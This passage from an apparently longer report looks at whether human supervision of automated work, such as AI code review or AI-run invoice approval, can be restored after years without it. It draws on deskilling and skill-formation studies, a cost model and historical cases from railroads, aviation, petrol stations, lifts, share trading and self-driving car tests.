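The doctors could have lost a skill, but three months is a short time to lose what they had practised for decades. They also kept using the software on other days, so they may have looked less carefully when it was off. If so, the old detection rate might return within weeks of removing the software, and switching back would be easy. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody took the software away permanently.

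Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, raises further doubts. The two groups of patients differed, and adjustment may not have removed all the effect. The later group had more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, which would work against the result. But it was also slightly younger, and adenomas are rarer in younger patients. The researchers also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The numbers of advanced adenomas and cancers did not fall significantly, though with only 14 cancers in total the study could hardly have detected a change.

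A Norwegian trial comes closer to the invoice company's situation because it removed the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before the software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory result. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

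| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' polyp detection hardly changed. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well without it afterwards as they had at the start. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with odds of finding a polyp up to 24% lower after the software than before, so a moderate loss is possible, but one as large as in the Polish study looks unlikely. The evidence on the inexperienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

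A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the researchers followed doctors at one centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved even without the software, and those with low rates stayed about the same. Developers of the software were on the study team, which is a reason to repeat the study elsewhere.

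*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI only in the Polish study. Given the Norwegian and Japanese results as well, skill loss in experienced people looks possible but far from established. All of these doctors also kept doing colonoscopies, whereas the invoice company's former approvers have not looked at an invoice for two years, and some will have left.

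### Training new reviewers who work with AI

The company will therefore need new people, who will probably learn the job with an AI assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well programmers learn this way. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

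According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on finding errors, which is what reviewers do. Using the assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI into six patterns of use. Those who let it write the code, relied on it increasingly, or had it fix their errors averaged between 24% and 39%. Those who asked it about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or had it write the code and then worked to understand it averaged between 65% and 86%. The participants chose these patterns themselves, and each group was small, so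 the more curious or more able programmers may have ended up in the higher-scoring groups.

Larger studies had similar results. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a controlled experiment with logic puzzles, found that people improved more if they put more effort into solving puzzles by themselves. How often they asked the AI for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for that effort and initial ability. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower progress among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions.

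AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI scored higher on a test than students without it, and part of the advantage remained a week later. One session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. The students in this experiment were there to learn, whereas Shen and Tamkin told their participants to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

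A company could use this difference when it trains approvers. Approvers who are measured from the first day by how many invoices they clear will probably let the assistant decide and learn little about the suppliers. They may learn faster than the approvers of ten years ago did if they have to judge each invoice themselves before they can ask the assistant why it disagrees. This training is slower and costs more in wages at the start, so a company in a hurry to stop a fraud is likely to choose the worse method.

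### A company where code outgrew its reviewers

AI agents may produce more than reviewers can read, even at a company that has kept its skilled reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their output within twelve months with the help of AI. Output was measured in pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

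The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. Total volume grew even faster because more developers were contributing, and the number of reviewers did not keep up.

| | Before the target | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
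| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the increase consisted of approvals without a comment. The share of human-reviewed pull requests that received only an approval without a comment rose from a little over half before the target to about seven in ten by the end.

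As a rough estimate from these figures, returning to human review of 89% of pull requests at the new volume would take about 31% more human reviews than the company was doing. To comment on 39% of them again, it would need 86% more reviews with comments. To give each reviewer the workload of early 2025, it would need twice as many reviewers. Its reviewers are its own developers, so it would have to hire more, take their time away from new code, or give up part of the doubled output. None of this extra work was needed when the target was set. It grew with each month of higher output, even though nobody had decided to abandon human review.

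It is less clear that the company should return to human review. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was about as likely to add a new feature as to fix a bug. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain. Unless that damage appears, the case shows how returning to review becomes harder, but does not show lock-in. The evidence also comes from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so the shift may have gone further there than at most companies.

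Public code shows a milder decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that publish AI software. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already lower than other contributors' in early 2024, so agents explain only part of the difference.

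Some companies have ruled out human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In the paper's survey, developers who used AI to help with reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This suggests that although automated review can replace human review, it does little to help people review more code.

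An agent that pays invoices, unlike one that writes code, does not create more work of the kind it handles, because the number of invoices depends on what the company buys. If the invoice company restored human supervision, it would therefore face roughly the same workload as before, unless suppliers' agents had started to send many small bills instead of one large one.

### Companies that brought people back

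Two well-known reversals happened in customer service. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. In August it reversed the decision, apologised to the staff and admitted that it had not adequately considered whether it needed the roles. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant.

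Both companies were able to return to human staff, which counts against strong lock-in for this kind of work. The bank did so within weeks, while the employees still knew the job, so its experience provides little evidence about a return after two years. Klarna's return took longer and was only partial. Customer service is also easier to hand back to people than invoice approval, because a new agent can start with simple questions and pass on the rest, while a new approver who does not know the suppliers may let through a forged invoice on her first day.

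### What restoring approval would cost the invoice company

Neither reversal gives a cost that the invoice company could use, so an estimate has to rest on assumptions. Suppose the company pays 400 invoices on each of 250 working days, or 100,000 a year. It has had no approvers for two years and now wants two. Each invoice will take two minutes of an approver's time, and an approver costs $30 an hour, the same as the hotel's clerk.

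| Item | Calculation | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit two approvers | 2 × $5,000 | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Train them for four weeks | 2 × 160 hours × $30 | $9,600 | Assumed |
| Pay somebody to train them | 80 hours × $50 | $4,000 | Assumed |
| Check the records of 1,000 suppliers | 250 hours × $30 | $7,500 | Assumed |
| Rebuild and test the approval software | 200 hours × $100 | $20,000 | Assumed |
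| Revise the bank mandate, controls and audit plan | 100 hours × $80 | $8,000 | Assumed |
| Check one invoice in ten twice for three months | 2,500 invoices × 2 minutes × $30 an hour | $2,500 | Assumed |
| Pay late charges in the first three months | 500 invoices × $25 | $12,500 | Assumed |
| **Total, paid once** | | **$74,100** | |
| Approvers' wages, every year | 100,000 invoices × 2 minutes × $30 an hour | $100,000 | Assumed |

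Only the $74,100 is a switching cost, because it results from the two years without approvers. The wages don't count, since a new company that chose human approval would pay them too. Spread over three years, the $74,100 comes to about $25,000 a year.

That amount determines when the company is locked in. If approvers would prevent less than $100,000 of losses a year, autonomous operation is better. If they would prevent more than about $125,000, a company that plans three years ahead gains by bringing them back. Between those figures, a company starting afresh would hire approvers, but this one will not because it removed them two years ago. If it wants its money back within a year, approvers would need to prevent about $174,000 of losses, so a short planning period alone could keep it operating autonomously when supervision would be better.

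In the earlier model of an industry, a joint return to supervision failed when it cost more each year than it gained. Here that would happen only if supervision was worth less than $25,000 a year to the company after wages.

The estimate is much more sensitive to how well the approvers read. Suppose each bad payment costs $20,000, which is another assumption. The approvers then have to stop slightly more than six a year to cover their wages and the cost of the return. If they catch half of the bad payments, the return pays off once there are about 12 or 13 a year, or 15 if every item in the $74,100 is doubled. If they catch only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test and the one sourced figure in the calculation, it takes about 46. A company with 20 bad payments a year would therefore save money by bringing back approvers if they read carefully enough to catch half, even at twice the estimated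 cost of the return, but not if they click through and catch only 13.6%.

The company could also have prepared for the return to human checking and made it cheaper. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee AI regularly do the underlying work without it. If one employee had checked 2% of invoices by hand during the two autonomous years, it would have taken her 67 hours a year and cost about $4,000 over the two years. She would have known the suppliers and could have trained the others. This would have saved at most the $21,100 cost of training, the trainer and the supplier records, so it would have been worth doing if the company thought the chance of going back was above about one in five. The errors she found would lower that threshold.

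The figures would be worse for a company that paid 5,000 invoices a day. The software would cost about the same, but the company would need 25 approvers and might take months to find them. Finding them would be even harder if a flaw in a widely used agent led many companies to look for experienced approvers in the same month.

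## Past cases in which human operators were kept or removed

Companies haven't used AI agents long enough for anyone to see whether an arrangement for human supervision or autonomous operation lasts decades beyond its original purpose. Railroads, airlines, stock exchanges, makers of self-driving cars, and owners of petrol stations and office buildings have all faced a similar choice about whether to keep people whose work a machine could do. For each case, we can ask what fixed the arrangement, when its original reason weakened, how long it lasted after that, and what ended or preserved it.

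Most of the operators in these cases ran or monitored a machine, and few approved a computer's decisions. The cases are therefore better evidence of how staffing arrangements persist than of how well a clerk checks invoices.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the boiler going while the engineer drove. Diesel locomotives have no fire to tend, but in October 1936, as American railroads began to use them for freight and switching, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen asked for a fireman on every type of locomotive. According to okthepk.ca's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, the agreement that followed on 28 February 1937 put firemen on diesels in main-line passenger service and on many others, though the lightest yard engines could run without one.

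The original reason therefore did not apply to the machines that the agreement covered. The railroads had few diesels in 1937, so the promise cost them little. By the late 1950s diesels had almost completely replaced steam, and the clause applied to most of the fleet.

The exception for light engines covered those with less than 90,000 pounds on the driving wheels, and the two sides fought over it. In November 1947 the Brotherhood held a strike ballot on the Pennsylvania Railroad over three yard diesels of 88,000 pounds, according to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 061 Report*. The Brotherhood later asked another board to abolish the exception.

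The union argued that a second person could watch the side of the track the engineer couldn't see, and could stop the train if the engineer collapsed. A presidential commission considered the safety case and reported on 28 February 1962 that freight and yard engines needed a fireman only in rare situations. But to guard against a collapse, it wanted every yard engine without a fireman to have a dead-man control, which stops the engine if the engineer lets go, as the D.C. Circuit recounts in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

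The unions did not accept the commission's report. On 28 August 1963 Congress imposed arbitration in a peacetime labour dispute for the first time, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). The National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964) describes how the arbitrators' award of 26 November allowed railroads to reduce the number of firemen. They could drop up to nine in ten freight and yard positions, mostly as the men who held them left. But the award expired after two years, and the dispute resumed. A later board's *PEB 177 Report* describes "recurrent national crises" over actual and threatened rail stoppages. In 1972 the two sides agreed to let the remaining jobs lapse as firemen retired or became engineers.

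That was 35 years after the agreement and ten years after the commission's finding. The Brotherhood represented about 27,800 of the large railroads' 670,000 employees, or 4.1%, according to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 164 Report*, but its members could stop the trains by striking. Management claimed that firemen and other unnecessary workers cost $600 million a year. That would be about $21,600 for each of the 27,800 people, several times what a railroad worker earned, so most of the alleged waste must have been in other jobs.

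Keeping firemen on most freight and yard work looks like lock-in. A railroad starting afresh in 1962 would have hired few firemen, but existing railroads kept them because of the threat of a strike over an earlier promise. A fresh start would have been worse for the firemen, who had built careers on that promise, and the settlements worked largely because they let the firemen finish those careers.

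### Petrol attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1949, and Oregon did the same in 1951. Oregon's legislators cited safety, including the risk that drivers would slip on wet ground, according to Convenience Store News' *Oregon Lifts Ban on Self-Service Gas* (2023). The safety argument weakened in the 1970s and 1980s, when self-service became normal in the rest of the country. Oregon kept its ban for about another 40 years, and New Jersey still has its ban.

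Oregon lifted its ban on self-service gas in stages. In 2016 it allowed self-service at night in counties with up to 40,000 people, and in 2018 it extended this to the daytime. The state-wide repeal took effect on 4 August 2023, after 72 years, as Fortune (2023) reported. Stations must still staff at least half of their pumps, according to the Rogue Valley Times' *Oregon self-serve gas bill will become law* (2023), and they may not charge less at self-service pumps.

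The rural exception also made it possible to measure the ban's cost. The economist Vitor Melo compared daily prices at Oregon stations from 2016 to 2019 and found that self-service lowered them by 4.4 cents a gallon in the counties that allowed it. Reason's *Study* puts the saving at $90 a year for a household with three drivers. Marie Dodds of the motoring organisation AAA disagrees that the ban had much effect on prices. In the East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023), she points out that petrol is expensive throughout the western region, although Oregon was the only state there with a ban.

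Both findings could be right. Petrol cost roughly $3 a gallon in those years, so the effect Melo found is about 1.5% of the price, and differences in taxes and transport between states could easily hide an effect that small. His comparison is the better test of the ban because it covers counties before and after a rule change.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect on jobs as carefully. The Northwest Grocery Association argued that the repeal would eliminate no jobs, because most stations had already closed half of their pumps for lack of staff (Boing Boing's *Oregon motorists can soon pump their own gas* (2023)). The association wanted the repeal, so its claim needs checking. If it is right, the shortage of attendants did more to end the ban than the weakness of the old safety argument.

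Attendants also help people who have difficulty pumping petrol. Dodds told the East Oregonian's *Q&A* that access for disabled or elderly drivers was one of AAA's main concerns, along with price. In New Jersey, polls have repeatedly found that most residents like having an attendant. If they would choose the ban on self-service again today, knowing what it costs, the ban reflects a preference rather than lock-in. But most of them have little experience of self-service, so it is hard to tell how much of the preference comes from the ban itself.

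### The third seat in the cockpit

Airline pilots also favored the crew size they were used to. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) found that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that crews of two were as safe, while pilots who flew in crews of two did not.

The third person was usually a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. After a series of accidents, the US Civil Aeronautics Board ruled in 1948 that every transport aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds must carry a flight engineer. Most manufacturers had opposed the requirement. The airlines' association said that engineers' old duties, such as repairs at remote airfields, no longer arose on domestic routes.

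In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could fly the aircraft safely. The FAA approved the DC-9 for a two-person crew that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Unlike a weight limit, a workload test can account for improvements in the cockpit.

Some airlines kept a third crew member after the weight limit ended because pilots' contracts required one. In 1970 federal arbitrators required three people on United's 737s until the next contract, and Western, Wien and Frontier also adopted three-person crews. A year later, an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly 737s with two because its routes had good weather and little traffic. Wien's pilots went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and did not settle until 1979. United flew its 737s with three until 1981, thirteen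 years after its first delivery, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

By then the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) was contesting the FAA's approval of a larger DC-9 with a crew of two. An agreement with the union averted a pilots' walkout on 2 March 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed the task force on 5 March. ALPA argued that a third person could look out for other aircraft, relieve the pilots at busy moments and help if one of them fell ill. The airlines replied that a third person with little to do becomes bored and distracts the others.

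Accident statistics had not settled the matter. Boeing found that crews of two had a better record, while R.K. Hinz of Western Airlines, using official findings on the causes of accidents, found that crews of three did. The task force did its own analysis, held ten days of hearings and rode in cockpits. It concluded that the record of two-person crews was at least as good as that of three-person crews, and that a third person on the new DC-9 "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. In 1980, aircraft with crews of two made 42% of scheduled passenger departures, and US scheduled airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million flights.

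McLucas and colleagues thought it was a mistake to dismiss ALPA's concerns as a cover for protecting jobs, and just as mistaken to suppose that the airlines cared only about profit. They accepted several of ALPA's worries but proposed remedies other than a third crew member, including collision avoidance systems, better training and fewer non-essential calls to the cockpit. ALPA's argument that a third crew member was needed to look out for other aircraft thus helped to produce a device that detects them continuously.

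New airliners soon needed only two pilots. Older ones, such as the Boeing 727, had a separate panel for the flight engineer and flew with an engineer until airlines retired them, in some cases after 2000. Rebuilding the cockpit of an ageing aircraft made no sense for most owners, so this is at worst the second of Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence. The cargo airline FedEx did convert its DC-10s to two pilots, which suggests that conversion was worth the cost for an aircraft with enough years of service left.

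### One pilot in the cruise

The next proposal is to leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. This appeals to airlines because a long-haul flight might need fewer pilots. European rules require two pilots on duty in every passenger jet, so EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, would have to change those rules first.

In a study for EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, asked whether such flights could be as safe as present ones. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In the version they tested, one pilot was away for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and hear a briefing. They found several functions of the second pilot that no existing system could replace:

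- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average. The available sensors are slower and less accurate, above all when the pilot is only partly incapacitated.
- A pilot who has just woken may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes. The test procedure told pilots to wait 15 minutes before taking part in decisions, and most found this difficult in an emergency.
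- Nobody cross-checks a pilot who is alone. In one simulated flight, the pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake stood until the other pilot came back.

There was also a more basic problem, as pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

The study concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that single-pilot cruise is as safe as cruise with two pilots. It did not find that single-pilot cruise is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not disclosed all of their planned technology, and the experiment on sleep had few participants. In that experiment, crews who had just cut short a rest period handled an engine fire as well as the other crews. The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety.

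The two-pilot rule does not meet the test for lock-in, because keeping it still has a benefit. Its supporters also give up little by keeping it. Rutten and colleagues expected no real savings from single-pilot cruise unless regulators also lengthened pilots' permitted duty hours, and they saw no sign that regulators would do so.

The rule puts the burden of proof on the new system, and a ban on single-pilot flights prevents anyone from collecting data on them. As a partial way around this, EASA wants airlines to use the new cockpit technology with two pilots on board first, so that the records can show whether it detects a drowsy pilot as well as a colleague does. A company could test an automatic check on invoices in the same way while its clerks still read them. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that EASA does not expect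 a decision until the end of the decade. ALPA's *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

The United States has decided to require a second pilot again in some business jets. For 40 years, FAA exemptions had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. On 28 September 2026, the FAA announced that it would stop issuing the exemptions and rescind those in force. The decision affects roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026) in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*.

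The FAA estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of other Citations certified for a single pilot, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). Both groups of jets were flown by one pilot, so the comparison does not measure how a second pilot affects the accident rate. The FAA also found widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions, including falsified records.

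After allowing some pilots to fly alone for 40 years, the FAA reversed course in a single policy statement. It could because the permission had always been an exception to a two-pilot rule that stayed in force. Owners can also hire from a large supply of pilots who are used to working in pairs. An industry that had flown every aircraft with one pilot for 40 years would have neither advantage.

### Lift operators

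Operators once drove lifts by hand, controlling the speed, stopping level with the floor and working the doors. Engineers had built push-button lifts by the 1890s, but for decades these suited mainly small buildings with little traffic. Around 1950, control systems became good enough to run a group of lifts in a busy office tower without operators.

Passengers' unease about automatic lifts kept operators in their jobs for a while, though no national rule or agreement did. Manufacturers responded with emergency telephones and stop buttons. In September 1945, a strike by lift operators and other building workers in New York kept a large part of the city's office staff from reaching their desks, which gave owners a strong reason to automate. By the 1970s few new buildings had operators. The economist James Bessen later examined about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only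 one, the lift operator, had disappeared largely because of automation.

The firemen's union could also stop work, and it kept its members' jobs for decades. The difference is probably that a landlord could convert one building without asking anybody else. The gain from matching, as defined in the earlier worked example, was close to zero because tenants don't care how the lifts next door work. Many owners also had to modernise their lifts eventually and could remove the operator then.

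The case shows how fast a human role can disappear when each owner decides alone. Nobody has had much reason to bring operators back, so the case provides no evidence about how hard that would be.

### Share trading after the flash crash

Share trading bears more directly on whether human operators return after being replaced, because automation there failed in public. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, people called specialists used to match buyers with sellers and were expected to trade with their own money when others would not. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules that protected a price from being bypassed only if a computer could trade on it immediately. The exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from about 80% in 2005 to about 25% in 2009, as orders moved to faster electronic rivals.

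On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% from the previous day's close and regained most of the loss within about 20 minutes. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. In September, the SEC and the futures regulator reported that an automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts had set off the fall, and that other traders' programs then withdrew from the market or sold. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

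Regulators responded with more automation and did not require specialists to handle the trades again. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013, price bands that block trades outside a set range replaced these pauses. Brokers also had to apply automatic limits to orders before they reached an exchange.

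There is some evidence of lock-in. During the crash, the New York exchange slowed trading in many shares so that people could step in, but traders could send their orders to exchanges that had not slowed. A single exchange could not restore human handling on its own, just as no firm in the worked example gains by leaving first. A regulator could have required every exchange to restore it, but many of the specialists had left by then.

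The stronger evidence suggests that automatic halts were the better remedy. The futures market stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. People had not prevented earlier crashes. On 19 October 1987, when they still handled most trades, the Dow fell by 22.6% and many dealers stopped answering their telephones. A halt also leaves people a role, because five minutes is long enough for a trader to decide whether a price makes sense.

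Trading halts can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times in one morning, and investors struggled to value funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. Human traders are still useful, too. The New York exchange closed its floor in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the economists Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch found that trading costs and volatility rose as a result. The floor was able to begin reopening two months later because its traders still had their jobs. Nobody has tested a full return to human handling at today's trading volumes, so whether it would have worked better than the halts is a matter of judgement.

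### Test drivers in California

California relaxed its requirement for human drivers much faster, after three and a half years. Its rules of September 2014 required every self-driving test car on public roads to have a trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. In April 2018 new rules allowed tests with nobody in the car, and that October Waymo received the first permit. The requirement still applies to companies without a driverless permit.

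The state legislature had anticipated driverless vehicles in its 2012 statute on self-driving cars and left the details to the Department of Motor Vehicles, so the department could easily drop the requirement for a human driver without a new vote. Companies also had to report collisions and the occasions when a driver took over. These reports were hard to compare between companies, which tested on different roads, but they gave the regulator some evidence from the supervised years before it stopped requiring a driver.

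The rule also had few defenders, because the test drivers worked for the companies that wanted to do without them and no established union depended on the job. By contrast, the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed bills to require a person in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed the bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. The process Pierson describes, in which laws create groups that defend them, therefore requires either time or a group that already exists.

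The change also proved reversible for one company. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits but left its permit for testing with a driver in force. Cruise could therefore return to an approved form of human supervision, though its owner, General Motors, gave up the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Waymo continued to operate without drivers, so the reversal did not spread to the industry.

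### How the cases compare

These nine cases, out of a great many, were included because they were already known. A dispute that lasts for decades leaves court rulings and official reports, while a staffing rule that a company drops after a year leaves almost no record. The cases therefore can't show how often human roles outlast their purpose, and they probably make persistence look more common than it is. An arrangement that lasts also isn't necessarily inferior to the alternatives. Airlines have kept two pilots for decades, and the best recent study could not show that one would be as safe.

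The evidence is also uneven, because the expense of keeping people too long was usually visible in wages or prices, while the harm from removing them would show up as accidents that a person might have prevented, which are much harder to count. The successful returns to human operators, in the Citations and on the New York trading floor, happened while many trained people were still working. None of the cases shows an industry trying to restore a role after everyone who knew it had left.

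| Arrangement | What fixed it | When its reason weakened | How long it lasted afterwards | What ended or preserved it | Lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen on diesels | Union agreement, 1937 | From the start on diesels; official finding in 1962 | 35 years from the agreement, 10 from the finding | Arbitration in 1963 and a settlement in 1972 that let jobs lapse | Yes, for most freight and yard work |
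| Petrol attendants, Oregon | State law, 1951 | 1970s and 1980s | About 40 years | Staff shortages and repeal in 2023; half of pumps still staffed | Possibly |
| Petrol attendants, New Jersey | State law, 1949 | 1970s and 1980s | Still in force | Residents' preference | Unclear |
| Third crew member on United's 737s | Pilots' contracts | 1967, when the FAA approved two | Until 1981 | A new crew agreement as the official view turned against three | Probably |
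| Two pilots in the cruise | EU safety rules | Not shown to have weakened | Does not apply | No proof that one pilot is as safe | No |
| One pilot in some Citations | FAA exemptions, for 40 years | Review from 2024 found breaches and a high accident rate | About two years | FAA policy of September 2026 | No |
| Lift operators | Manual controls and passengers' unease | About 1950 | About 20 years | Owners converted one building at a time | No |
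| Electronic share trading | Competition and the SEC's rules of 2005 | In doubt since the crash of 2010 | Still in place | Automatic halts | Probably not |
| Test drivers in California | State rules, 2014 | Gradually, as the cars improved | At most three and a half years | New rules in 2018 | No |
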